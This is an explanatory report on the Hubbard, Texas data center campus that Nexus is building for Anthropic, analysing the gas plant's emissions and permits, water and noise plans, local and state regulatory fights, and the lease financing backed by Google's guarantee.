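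| Gas engine | 9,025 | 108,000 | 2.1 |
| Simple-cycle turbine | 10,688 | 128,000 | 2.5 |

For the same electricity, emissions vary by about 40% depending on the choice of machine. The figures leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches the plant. They also assume constant full output, but some of the 24 engines would always be in reserve. The figure of about 2 million tonnes a year for Hubbard's first permit is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

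At 1.6 GW, the daily gas requirement rises to about 346,000 million Btu and annual emissions to 6.7 million tonnes. If a quarter of the plant stood in reserve, leaving 1.2 GW running, annual emissions would be about 5 million tonnes. Each $1 increase in the price of gas per million Btu would then add about $95 million a year to the fuel bill. Some of Anthropic's power-purchase agreements pass fuel costs to it without a cap, and if Hubbard's does, Anthropic would bear that increase.

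The permit documents contain a far larger figure for the plant's potential greenhouse gas emissions, which Bird and colleagues report as 22.7 million short tons (20.6 million tonnes) a year. That is nearly ten times the 500 MW example and three times what a 1.6 GW plant would emit at full output. It is also almost half of New York City's total emissions in 2024. The figure is a poor guide to the first phase's emissions because it assumes that Nexus builds the whole plant it wants permission for over the long run, and runs it at the maximum its permits would allow.

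### Hubbard among other Texas gas projects

Bird and colleagues found that companies were planning 74 gas plants for US data centers, 32 of them in Texas. The table compares the Hubbard plant with six of the others, using capacities and emissions from their study. The last column shows each plant's potential emissions divided by the electricity it would make in a year at full capacity.

| Project | Capacity (MW) | Greenhouse gases (million short tons a year) | Short tons per MWh |
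|---|---|---|---|
| Project Matador | 11,280 | 40.3 | 0.41 |
| GW Ranch | 7,650 | 33.2 | 0.50 |
| Hubbard | 7,227 | 22.7 | 0.36 |
| Kilby | 2,869 | 13.9 | 0.55 |
| VoltaGrid, Shackelford County | 2,582 | 10.6 | 0.47 |
| Goodnight | 933 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Misae | 519 | 2.2 | 0.49 |

On paper, Hubbard is one of the largest of these projects and has the lowest emissions for its capacity. Its rate of 0.36 short tons per megawatt-hour is lower than the 0.43 that Bird and colleagues assume for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient type. Nexus might be planning to use unusually efficient machines, or the permit might not let every machine run all year.

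The first explanation could also explain why sources disagree about the plant's size. Thomas says the pending permit covers up to 5.2 GW of GE turbines, while Bird and colleagues list 7,227 MW. In a combined-cycle plant, roughly a third of the electricity comes from steam turbines, which burn no fuel of their own. If Thomas's figure covers only the gas turbines, steam turbines could supply most or all of the 2 GW difference. The best combined-cycle plants come close to 0.36 short tons per megawatt-hour. Alternatively, Nexus may have reduced its application between April 2026, the date of the records Bird and colleagues used, and November, when Thomas was writing.

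Totals for the other giant projects also vary. Inside Climate News gives 24 million tons a year for Project Matador, near Amarillo, compared with 40.3 million in the table. The lower figure probably leaves out a planned expansion. According to environmental lawyer Hester (2026), the project's developer won approval for 90 turbines in February and applied a month later to add 5 GW.

Thomas counts 24 GW of permitted on-site gas plants for Texas data centers. About 3 GW of that is operating or under construction, and most of the total may never run. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Inside Climate News that it was "nearly impossible" to distinguish realistic proposals from fanciful ones. Hubbard's first phase has better prospects than most because it has a tenant and a financing package, and Thomas describes construction as well underway.

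### How the plan grew from 600 MW to 1.6 GW

The FT expected 500 MW by the end of 2026, which is very close to the 490 MW of engines that the permits allow. This suggests that the newspaper's figure referred to electricity rather than finished data halls. The date was ambitious, since engine deliveries were due to begin only in the middle of that year.

The FT's long-run figure of 7.7 GW may also come from permit documents. Adding the engines' 490 MW to the 7,227 MW listed by Bird and colleagues gives 7,717 MW. Cleanview's planned expansion of 7,200 MW could then come directly from Nexus's application, which is a better explanation than that it was subtracted from the FT's figure. The match between 7,717 MW and the FT's figure could be a coincidence, particularly if the 7,227 MW already includes the engines.

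If the match is real, Nexus was already considering a very large plant by March 2026, when the first phase was still about 500 MW. By July, Nexus had a tenant and prospective lenders for 1.6 GW. The 600 MW figure from December 2025 may describe the engines plus some extra capacity, or an intermediate plan that Nexus abandoned.

The 490 MW of engines would support about 300 MW of computers, with a quarter of the engines in reserve and overhead equal to a fifth of the IT load. That should be enough for HB1, the first building, due for completion in October 2027, even if each building draws the 250 MW that a 1.6 GW plant would allow. HB2 is due in January 2028, and the two buildings together could have an IT load of about 500 MW, so Nexus would need some of the turbines running by early 2028 to use both fully. It would have to obtain the second permit and install and test the machines within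 about 14 months of Thomas's report. If each building draws only 125 MW, the engines could run both, and Nexus would not urgently need the turbines until the third or fourth building.

Other developers are also building ahead of their permits. In Shackelford County, Vantage Data Centers is constructing ten buildings at once for OpenAI, although its power supplier, VoltaGrid, has a permit for only 709 MW of a planned 2.6 GW. Thomas expects VoltaGrid to get its larger permit before the state's new governor takes office in January 2027, but he considers Hubbard at significantly greater risk. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that TCEQ resumed issuing data center permits in November after a pause ordered by the outgoing governor. The incoming governor has promised a longer pause. If that pause holds up the turbine application,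 Anthropic could be left in 2028 with finished buildings at Hubbard but too little electricity to run them at full capacity.

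## Water, residents, and county and state decisions

The campus has to find most of its own water as well as its own power. Nexus explained how to about 250 people at a town hall in Hubbard in November 2025, and again at a county hearing on 10 February 2026. Over the rest of the year, construction continued while Nexus faced objections from residents, gave up a proposed tax agreement with the county and probably fell under a statewide pause on environmental permits.

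### The water plan

Nexus named three sources of water at those meetings, according to the Lakelander. The main source would be rain collected in retention ponds. Hubbard's wastewater plant has agreed to supply up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated effluent, which is sewage cleaned well enough to reuse. The Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District, which regulates local pumping, has approved a backup well.

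Jerry Schafer, Nexus's director of regulatory affairs, told the town hall that studies showed the site would capture 2 billion gallons of rain a year. An inch of rain on the 2,000-acre site is about 54 million gallons, so 2 billion gallons is nearly 37 inches. Places between Waco and Dallas get roughly 35 to 40 inches in an average year, so Schafer's figure is about equal to all the rain that falls on the site. Nexus could capture that much only if almost none of it soaked into the ground, evaporated or ran off.

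Even on a larger site of 2,900 acres, 2 billion gallons is about 25 inches of water, or two-thirds of the rainfall, which is far more than normally runs off fields. An open pond in Central Texas also usually loses more water to evaporation over a year than it gains from rain falling on it, although Nexus said it would use engineered methods to limit this loss. The table converts the claim and some more modest assumptions into gallons per day, using 37 inches of rain.

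| Source | Gallons per day |
|---|---|
| Rain, as Nexus claimed | 5.5 million |
| A fifth of the rain on 2,000 acres | 1.1 million |
| All the rain on four single-story roofs (45 acres) | 124,000 |
| Treated wastewater, at most | 100,000 |

Whether the shortfall matters depends on how Nexus cools the computers. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 600 MW campus that removed all its heat this way would use about 5.6 million gallons a day, or 2 billion a year, and the larger campus Nexus is now building would need more. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and blows the heat away with fans. It needs a large initial fill and only small top-ups, but its fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling does.

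A campus might need little water, judging by the plans for Comanche Circle, a data center project in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth. According to The Texas Tribune, its developer asked the local water district for 95 million gallons to fill its system and 150,000 gallons a day afterward. The developer later said the request was wrong and that its three data centers, which together could draw up to 3 GW of power, would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day. These figures are the developer's forecasts. If Nexus chose a similar design, rain from the roofs and the city's wastewater could cover daily needs at Hubbard, but they would cover only a few percent if it used evaporative cooling.

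The Lakelander gave neither the cooling method nor the campus's total water demand, so Hubbard residents could not check whether the plan would meet that demand. The power plant adds to the uncertainty because gas engines need little water, but the steam turbines in a combined-cycle plant can use a lot unless they are air-cooled.

Wastewater is the most dependable of the sources, because people keep using water in a drought, but the supply can't grow much unless the city does. Hubbard has about 1,400 residents, so 100,000 gallons a day is about 70 gallons per resident, probably most of what the city's plant treats.

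Nexus also plans to use AirJoule equipment that draws water from the air. It passes air over a material that absorbs water vapor, then uses waste heat to release the vapor, which condenses into water. Hubbard would have enough heat for this, since releasing 100,000 gallons a day takes at least 11 MW, about 2% of the heat that 500 MW of computers give off. Moving enough air would be harder. On a warm day of average humidity, that much water is spread through about a billion cubic feet of air, and no machine captures all of it. The equipment could supplement the other sources, but replacing the claimed 5.5 million gallons of rain would take an installation more than 50 times the size of one that produces 100,000 gallons a day.

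### Noise and jobs

Nexus surveyed the existing noise around the site and promised a final design that keeps the campus at 65 decibels or less, which it compared to a normal conversation. The comparison is fair for loudness, but a power plant runs all night. Regulators often use a day-night average that adds 10 decibels to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. On that scale, a constant 65 decibels counts as about 71. In 1974 the EPA identified 55 on the same scale as the outdoor level that would protect people from annoyance.

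The newspaper's account of the promise doesn't give a measuring point for the 65-decibel target, which means little without one. Sound from a single source weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the level were 65 decibels at 1,000 feet from the generators, it would be about 45 decibels two miles away, quiet but probably audible on a still night in the country. If the target applies at the edge of Nexus's land, a neighbor living by the fence could hear the full 65 decibels.

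Nexus expects around 2,500 construction jobs over several years. It gave no number for permanent jobs, some of which would be highly technical and require people to move to Hubbard, while local workers could fill others. The concept plan for one of the Hood County proposals, reported by The Texas Tribune, lists 2,000 workers at the peak of construction and 220 permanent ones. The same ratio would give Hubbard about 275 permanent jobs, which is probably too high because Nexus's 2,500 may count everyone who works on the site over the years rather than the number at the peak.

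### Residents' objections and the company's replies

Many of the objections were about secrecy. Amy Teal, from Whitney in the same county, asked why Nexus's November town hall had not allowed recording, and wanted the county to wait for a meeting that could be recorded. A Nexus representative replied that he didn't know who had asked for that, and that the company was accessible and scheduling regular town halls. His reply didn't address her request for a public record of the company's promises.

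County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners, said Nexus first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later said about 3,000, according to KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement*. He also disputed an online article that described a community partnership between Nexus, Hubbard and Hill County. Nexus had not replied to KXXV's request for comment when the station published its story. Brassell's account makes it more likely that the county learned of the site's full size late, though Nexus may have bought the land in stages.

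At a county meeting on 24 February, Jeff Mashburn, who said he had worked on energy projects and data centers, asked whether the on-site plant would connect to the grid and how a fault there might affect everyone else. The Lakelander reported no answer at the meeting. Nexus has told regulators that the plant has no connection to any utility, which largely answers his questions, since a fault in an isolated plant can't spread to the public grid.

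Concerns about property values, health and noise are harder to settle. Linda Polley, whose family has owned land in the county for generations, thought that data centers, like wind and solar farms, would lower property values. In April a resident KXXV named as Linda Pauley, presumably the same person, raised concerns about asthma, heart conditions and noise for people living perhaps two miles away. A Nexus representative had told the February hearing that the federal government would closely regulate the plant's emissions. Regulation would limit the pollution but not eliminate it, and the turbines that would produce most of it still lack their permit.

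Teal also believed Nexus would build in Hill County with or without a tax break, so she argued that the county had no reason to offer one. Later events supported her argument.

### The tax negotiations

On 10 February the commissioners approved a reinvestment zone for the campus. A Texas county must create one before it can consider a tax abatement, which reduces a property owner's taxes for a set period. The zone did not itself lower Nexus's taxes, and the commissioners went into closed session that day to discuss an abatement.

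Nexus wanted a payment in lieu of taxes, an agreement to pay the county fixed sums instead of property tax that varies with assessed value. Megan Claydon, a senior vice president at Nexus, had told the November town hall that this would give both sides predictable figures for 10 years. She said the company wanted no tax incentive from any other local body and that this was "not a free ride". Neither side published the proposed sums, so the size of the discount Nexus sought is not publicly known.

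The sums could have been large for a rural county. At an illustrative county tax rate of 40 cents per $100 of value, every $1 billion of taxable property would bring in $4 million a year. At their estimated cost of $800 million, the two buildings on the state register would bring in $3.2 million a year, not counting the power plant or the computers.

Brassell announced on 7 April that Nexus had withdrawn its abatement request. Nexus gave the county no reason. The Lakelander quoted Brassell as saying the withdrawal "could be due to our negotiation tactics", though he wasn't sure. Residents had repeatedly spoken against the abatement at meetings. The Financial Times had also reported Anthropic's lease eleven days before the announcement, so Nexus may by then have cared more about speed and good relations than about a discount. It completed its financing in August without the agreement.

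The county gained the right to tax the campus in full but lost a chance to set conditions. Commissioner Jim Holcomb told KXXV that he had "mixed emotions" because the county had hoped to use the deal to limit the effects on nearby communities while still gaining economically. In 2025, Hood County Judge Ron Massingill made a similar case for waiving a developer's taxes, arguing that such a negotiation might be the only leverage a Texas county would ever have over a data center.

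### Why the county could not simply refuse

Texas counties have only the powers that the state legislature gives them. Robert Paterson, a planning professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the state treats counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers". Cities can use zoning to control what people build where, but counties generally can't. The Hubbard campus lies just outside the city limits, so no local government had an ordinary zoning decision to make.

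The newspaper calculated that 12% of the state's existing data centers are in unincorporated areas, outside any city, compared with nearly half of those now planned. The lack of regulation there attracts developers, but so do cheap land and access to gas and power lines.

Hood County commissioners tested the limits of county authority in February 2026, when they first voted on a moratorium. They had a better legal argument than most, because a 1999 state law gives the county special powers to protect the watershed around Lake Granbury. On the day of the vote, state senator Paul Bettencourt asked the Texas attorney general to investigate any county that attempted a moratorium. He cited HB 2559, a 2025 law that, according to Industrial Info, sets out how municipalities can impose one, and argued that counties have no constitutional authority to do so. The commissioners rejected the proposal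 3-2, and a second attempt also failed.

They then tried stricter development rules and revoked their approval of an 862-acre project after a local utility refused to supply it with water. The developer, Pacifico Energy, sued about three weeks later. The cost of defending such a case can deter a small county even if its lawyers think it could win.

### The Hill County moratorium

Hill County went further than Hood County. In May 2026 its commissioners passed what was apparently the first moratorium on data center construction adopted by any Texas county. It was to last up to a year but ended in less than a month.

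The developer RCM Hill LLC sued on 27 May in federal court in Austin, seeking $100 million in damages. Goldenstein reports that it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a data center. It argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers" and that the delay might prevent it from meeting the state's requirements for requesting a grid connection. On 4 June the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers, which Brassell considered legally sounder because it draws on existing state statutes.

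RCM Hill appears to have no connection with Nexus. It was still under contract to buy its land, while Nexus owned its site and had been preparing it since 2025. RCM Hill's complaint about grid connections would also make little sense for a campus that generates its own electricity.

The moratorium probably had no effect on Hubbard. A local writer who passed the site regularly described crews working there every day in early June, and Nexus registered its first building with the state a week after the repeal. Brassell said the county would have loved to stop every project, but "that's not what the moratorium did". He considered it a success because some less desirable developers left and the county gained time to learn about others. In February he had told residents that Nexus was the only active data center project he knew of, so the county seems to have acted mainly against later projects.

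The checklist could still affect Nexus if the county applies it to the third and fourth buildings. But the county repealed its moratorium eight days after a lawsuit, and it would have to be confident of its authority before using the checklist to delay a $16 billion project.

### Governor Abbott's two pauses

The state has powers that counties lack, and Governor Greg Abbott used some of them in 2026 as opposition to data centers spread ahead of his November reelection campaign. An August order dealt with grid connections. The "freeze" that autumn was a 21 September order to TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator, which issues air permits and permits for stormwater runoff from construction sites. The two orders affected Hubbard differently.

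| | Grid connections | Environmental permits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Agencies | Public Utility Commission and ERCOT | TCEQ |
| What stopped | Approval of new data center connections | Approval of data center permits |
| Position in early December | Audit findings due 10 December | Reviews resumed in mid-November |
| Hubbard campus | Almost certainly not covered | Turbine application probably covered |

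In the August order, Abbott told the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data center applying for a grid connection before approving any more. The subheading of the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said the audit must come before "any data center project moves forward", but the detailed instructions covered only projects in ERCOT's connection process. The law firm Jones Day interpreted the order the same way in *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) counted about 300 large data centers facing possible delays, but the order did not cover many others.

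The audit's questions covered developers' tax breaks, power, water sources, cooling systems, noise controls and owners. Hill County residents had been raising largely the same subjects since the winter. But a campus with no application for a grid connection was not clearly required to answer, so Nexus may have avoided the most thorough set of questions any Texas authority has put to the industry.

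Anthropic made a more general commitment. On 14 August Abbott announced that it and two other companies would comply with his standards for data centers, in a press release carried by the Waco Tribune-Herald (2026). He said the standards protect the grid, conserve water, respect neighborhoods and make data centers pay their own way. Nexus designs the water system and the generators at Hubbard, so Anthropic could honor the pledge there only through its lease terms or by persuading its landlord.

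The September order closed the gap for projects that make their own power. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that Abbott told TCEQ to issue no permits for data centers until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, the state's water planning agency, had finished their audits. TCEQ would then have to consider the results in its decisions. The headline of RGV Business Journal's *Abbott freezes all state permits for data centers* (2026) described the order as halting projects "even off the grid". News reports of the order mention no exemption for any type of data center.

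TCEQ continued some data center permitting despite the pause. The monitoring group FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions by the agency in the weeks after the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The agency fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer to it in 14 cases, approved stormwater coverage in 11, certified seven emissions estimates, and issued three public notices.

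Abbott's press secretary replied that the order applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that TCEQ had approved none. The first claim is a reasonable interpretation of the order, but the 11 stormwater approvals contradict the second. TCEQ then suspended 17 construction permits and shut down the automated filing system used for them, as Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits* reported. Applicants had to file on paper so that staff could review each request.

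Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that grid officials had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed normal reviews, Emily Foxhall reported in The Texas Tribune. The pause lasted less than eight weeks. Abbott's letter seemed to require it to continue until ERCOT delivered its findings, but ERCOT had only collected the data. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign for resuming permitting before communities could see the results.

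### What the pause meant for Hubbard

The September order could not undo Nexus's June 2025 permit for its gas engines, so Nexus could keep building the first part of the power plant. The order could block the pending application for turbines, however, because Abbott had ordered a halt to "all permits sought by data centers" and the turbines would serve only data centers.

On 19 October, TCEQ's interim executive director, Steven Schar, wrote to Abbott that staff were screening applications and pausing those subject to the order. The turbine application was probably among those paused, although press reports on the screening don't name Nexus. A developer could perhaps have argued that its application was for a power plant and not a data center, but Abbott's office did not use that argument to defend the 35 actions that FracTracker and Public Citizen objected to, which concerned gas plants for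 data centers. The order delayed approval of the turbine application by at most about eight weeks, and by less if engineers kept working on the file.

By early December TCEQ was free to approve the turbines. ERCOT was due to report its full findings on 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission was to discuss them a week later. By early November ERCOT had responses for 93% of the 465 projects in the community-impact review, which it considered enough for a meaningful analysis. The findings could give TCEQ reasons to ask for more from pending applicants, including those that don't want a grid connection.

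Hinojosa adds more uncertainty. She takes office in January 2027 and campaigned on keeping approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. TCEQ's commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, so she can't replace them all at once, but the agency followed Abbott's letter and might follow hers. The regular legislative session begins in January and can run until the end of May. Nexus can't start building its turbines without the permit, so a pause through May would leave it about seven months to install and test them before its second building is due in January 2028.

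## Anthropic's leases and Google's guarantee

Nexus can borrow for the Hubbard campus because Anthropic has promised to rent it and Google has promised to pay if Anthropic doesn't. The contracts are private. Journalists' sources have described what the contracts cover, but not the rent, the length of the leases or the limit on what Google could owe.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic won a competitive process to become the campus's main tenant, The Next Web reported in August, citing Bloomberg. The losing bidders' names are not public. Their interest would have helped Nexus negotiate a higher rent, and it gave lenders some reason to think another company would take the buildings if Anthropic left.

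Accounts of the lease changed between March and July. Cleaner Energy Solutions' *Google Nears Deal to Finance Anthropic's $5B Texas Data Center*, a commentary on the FT's story, described a single lease signed in March. At the end of July, Tolomia reported four data center leases and a set of power-purchase agreements, long contracts to buy a plant's electricity on set terms. The March account may have been simplified, or Anthropic may have signed new leases as the first phase grew. With separate leases, Anthropic could start paying rent on each building only when Nexus hands it over.

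The lenders need the power agreements as much as the leases. The on-site plant almost certainly has no grid connection, so if Anthropic stopped buying its electricity, Nexus could not sell the electricity to anyone else and the plant would earn nothing toward its debt.

A contract of this type usually has a fixed charge for keeping the generators available and a separate charge for the fuel they burn. Anthropic's S-1 describes similar terms, according to the newsletter Global Data Center Hub. Some of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that it pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. The fuel costs passed on to Anthropic include those of dedicated gas plants at some planned facilities. Hubbard fits that description, although the newsletter doesn't name the facilities.

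### The missing terms and some comparisons

BTW Media, a technology news site, noted on 1 August that the financing's pricing, length and lending conditions were undisclosed. The main terms of the leases are also undisclosed, but other companies have published terms for comparable deals. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, gives the terms of two Anthropic deals from the suppliers' filings: a lease in Kentucky from TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now builds data centers, and an agreement to rent computing from SpaceX. Cipher Mining, another bitcoin company, announced a third comparable deal in September 2025, a lease to Fluidstack at Barber Lake, Texas.

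| Term | Hubbard | Comparable agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Not public | About $3 billion over 10 years for 168 MW (Cipher) |
| Length | Not public | 20 years (TeraWulf), 10 years (Cipher) |
| Start | Not public | As TeraWulf delivers about 401 MW in 2027 and 2028 |
| Exit | Not public | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (SpaceX) |

The TeraWulf lease is probably the best guide to the length of the Hubbard lease, because it has the same tenant, a similar size and similar delivery dates. Anthropic's S-1 also mentions 20-year terms for some dedicated sites. The SpaceX agreement is a poor guide to exit rights, because Anthropic is buying a cloud service from SpaceX, which could rent the same machines to someone else. Banks would be unlikely to finance four new buildings and a power plant for a tenant that could leave in three months.

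Cipher's figures work out to a rent of about $1.8 million a year per megawatt of IT load. At that rate, Hubbard would cost Anthropic about $900 million a year for 500 MW and $1.8 billion for 1 GW. Over 20 years that would be $18 billion to $36 billion before any annual increases, and electricity would presumably be extra. The true rent could be well outside this range, since Cipher agreed its price a year earlier for a much smaller site.

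According to its S-1, Anthropic had signed some leases by 30 June 2026 that had not yet started, and it expects them to start between 2026 and 2028. The first two Hubbard buildings should be complete by January 2028, so their leases fit that period. If Anthropic had also signed leases for the other two by 30 June, it expects to have all four buildings by the end of 2028, earlier than Cleanview's 2029 date for the fourth building.

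### How the guarantee works

Google has guaranteed both the rent and the power payments. Its contract for Hubbard is private, but Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report covering the period to 30 June, sets out the general terms of its data center guarantees. The example below uses invented dollar amounts to show how Hubbard's guarantee would work if it follows those terms.

1. Anthropic owes Nexus $100 million a month for rent and electricity. Nexus uses this money to run the campus and repay its lenders, and the owners keep what is left.
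2. Anthropic stops paying. Google pays the missing $100 million each month, up to an agreed limit, and Nexus continues to repay its lenders.
3. Google takes over the leases and either uses the buildings itself or sublets them. If it finds a tenant at $60 million a month, its loss falls to $40 million a month.
4. Under certain conditions, or after a set period, Google can end the arrangement by making a termination payment. Cash or shares from the other parties may cover part of the cost.

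A guarantor can normally also claim reimbursement from the company that defaulted. But a tenant that has stopped paying rent probably has many other creditors, so Google might recover little that way.

Alphabet's guarantees have up to 15 years left, and the maximum it could owe falls as tenants pay their rent. If Anthropic's Hubbard leases last 20 years, Google's guarantee will probably end before the leases do. This would not put the lenders at risk if Nexus has repaid them by then.

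Google gave only as much support as the banks required to complete the financing, according to Tolomia. Yicai's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief, attributes this to one person familiar with the talks. The limit on Google's support could be a sum of money, a number of years or both.

Reports also differ on what Google guaranteed. The July reports described a guarantee of Anthropic's lease and power payments, but in August The Next Web wrote that Google had guaranteed the senior debt, the loans repaid first if a borrower fails. A lease guarantee pays out when Anthropic defaults, while a debt guarantee would pay whenever Nexus could not repay its loans, even if the cause was a construction delay.

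The July version is more likely to be right because it came with details of the contracts and matches the terms in Alphabet's 10-Q, which let Google take over a tenant's leases. The August wording may be shorthand for a lease guarantee large enough to repay the senior debt.

### What Google does not cover

Under the July terms, Google would not have to cover any rent until Anthropic's obligation to pay had begun. BTW Media similarly notes that the structure could shift part of Anthropic's credit risk to Google while leaving construction and power risks with others. If Nexus finishes a building a year late, its lenders and owners bear the cost of the delay.

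The gas turbines don't have a permit, so a finished building might not have enough electricity. It isn't clear from public accounts of the leases whether Anthropic must start paying when the building is ready or only when the power is available. If payment depends on power, Anthropic could withhold rent without defaulting, so Google would owe nothing and the lenders would have to wait. A careful bank would have insisted on reserves or other protection against such a delay.

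### Why the lenders look to Google

Lenders to a project like this need to know who will pay the rent in 10 or 15 years. As an illustration, if Anthropic had a 3% chance of defaulting each year, its chance of defaulting within 15 years would be about 37%. If Google's annual chance were 0.1%, its 15-year chance would be about 1.5%. The lenders lose their rental income only if both companies default, which can't be more likely than a default by Google. The banks can therefore treat the rent as if Google owed it, up to the limit of its guarantee.

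Google has a long record and plenty of money. Its parent, Alphabet, held $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June and had $98 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet's operations brought in $85 billion of cash in six months.

Anthropic is financially stronger than a typical startup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, and it has few years of results to support such a long-range forecast. The banks negotiating in July also had less public information, since Anthropic did not publish its S-1 until October.

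### From construction loans to a guarantee and a stake

Google's reported part in the project changed over five months.

| Month in 2026 | Google's reported role | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| March | Construction loans to Nexus | In preparation |
| June | Guarantee of rent on Anthropic's planned data centers in general | Under discussion |
| July | Guarantee of the Hubbard leases and power agreements, plus a stake of about 20% | Bank loan in advanced talks |
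| August | Guarantee of the senior debt | Financing complete |

Coinlive noted that banks were already competing to lend in March, so the idea of a bank loan predated July. Google's own loan, however, disappeared. Octus, a credit news service, still repeated the March description of Google's role in its article about the bank talks. But the bank-led loan of about $15 billion and Eagle Point's $1.3 billion loan account for the whole August package, which leaves little room for a third large lender.

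Google and Anthropic most likely changed the plan in the spring, because by June Anthropic was reportedly seeking Google's backing for its leases in general. Asked about the report, Google declined to comment on rumors or speculation, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. The change would have suited Google, because a loan uses cash immediately, while a guarantee costs nothing unless the tenant defaults. Alternatively, the FT's sources may have had only a loose idea of the terms in March.

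In return for its support, Google was due to receive about 20% of the project. The stake covers both the data center and the power plant, according to Techstrong IT, a technology news site. The stake's value depends on how much the campus is worth beyond its debts. If the finished campus were worth $20 billion and still owed $16 billion, the owners' share would be $4 billion and Google's part $800 million. If the campus were worth less than its debts, the stake would be worth almost nothing, which could easily happen just when Anthropic was failing and Google had to pay Anthropic's rent.

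Only part of this was on the record when the financing closed. Eagle Point's statement, reported by w.media, confirmed that funding for the first phase was complete. The guarantee comes from Bloomberg's reporting. The Next Web's account of the closing doesn't mention the 20% stake for Google, so the best evidence for it is still the July description of a deal under negotiation. Google may have received 20% or a different share.

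### Google's earlier guarantees

Google developed this kind of arrangement with bitcoin miners, which had land and power but no track record as data center landlords. In August 2025 TeraWulf leased space at its Lake Mariner site in New York State to Fluidstack, a young company with little credit history. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. The next month Google guaranteed $1.4 billion for Fluidstack at Cipher's Barber Lake site, in return for rights to buy about 5% of Cipher.

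TeraWulf then sold $3.2 billion of bonds to build at Lake Mariner, and Cipher sold $1.4 billion for Barber Lake. Each bond issue was the same size as Google's guarantee and less than half the rent due under the contracts. "The minimum lenders required" may therefore mean enough to repay the construction debt if the tenant fails. If so, Google's guarantee at Hubbard would be close to $15 billion, the size of the bank loan.

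Google's stake in the Hubbard deal is in the campus and its power plant, whereas the bitcoin miners gave Google rights to shares in their companies. Unlike in the miners' deals, Google's guarantee at Hubbard also covers electricity, because the campus has its own plant.

Google has supported other sites intended for Anthropic. AskFuzz, a website that summarizes news, reports that Google guarantees lease payments at five US data centers, and connects them with a $35 billion financing for Anthropic that it credits entirely to Google. According to Cape Fear Advisors' more precise reading of company filings, Google's guarantees are for the buildings, while the $35 billion is the debt of a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

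### What Alphabet discloses

Alphabet publishes one total for all the data center guarantees it has signed, which is the most it could have to pay if every tenant defaulted. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) gives the September 2025 figure, and the next two come from Alphabet's 10-Q. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) takes the latest figure from Alphabet's October filing.

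| Date | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $48.0 billion |

Alphabet had promised a further $27.7 billion of guarantees that it had not yet signed. This includes $10 billion for Crux AI, a computing venture that it partly owns with the investment firm Blackstone.

Sean notes that Alphabet doesn't name the tenants or developers it covers, so the filings can't confirm the Hubbard guarantee. But the total rose by only $4.2 billion between June and September, when Nexus completed its financing. A new guarantee of about $15 billion would have raised it by more unless others of a similar size had ended.

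Google may have signed the Hubbard guarantee by June, in which case it is part of the $43.8 billion. The Energy Mag's July report supports this because it described the guarantee as already given while the bank loan was still being negotiated. Alternatively, the guarantee may be much smaller than the bank loan, or it could be among those Alphabet had promised but not signed, although banks would not normally complete a loan without a binding guarantee.

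Alphabet treats the guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt. It uses default rates and its rights under each contract to estimate what settling them would cost today, and records that amount as a liability. At the end of June the liability was $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum. Alphabet evidently thought widespread defaults were unlikely, or expected to recover most of the cost by reusing the buildings.

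The liability was $746 million higher than at the end of 2025, but Alphabet recorded a loss of only $77 million on these contracts over the half-year. It had probably received something of similar value, such as shares or rights to buy them, in exchange for taking on the rest of the increase. If so, the developers are paying Google roughly what Alphabet estimates the risk is worth.

Alphabet separately reports another group of guarantees, which help suppliers order power equipment that takes a long time to make. Their maximum was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, an extract from the annual report, and $22.8 billion by September 2026, according to Sean. The equipment is for plants that will supply Alphabet, so the guarantees probably don't cover the Hubbard plant, which will supply Anthropic.

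### The case for the arrangement

Google's guarantee lets an untested developer borrow about $15 billion on better terms than it could get alone. On a loan of that size, each percentage point off the interest rate saves $150 million a year. Some of that saving may be passed on to Anthropic as lower rent.

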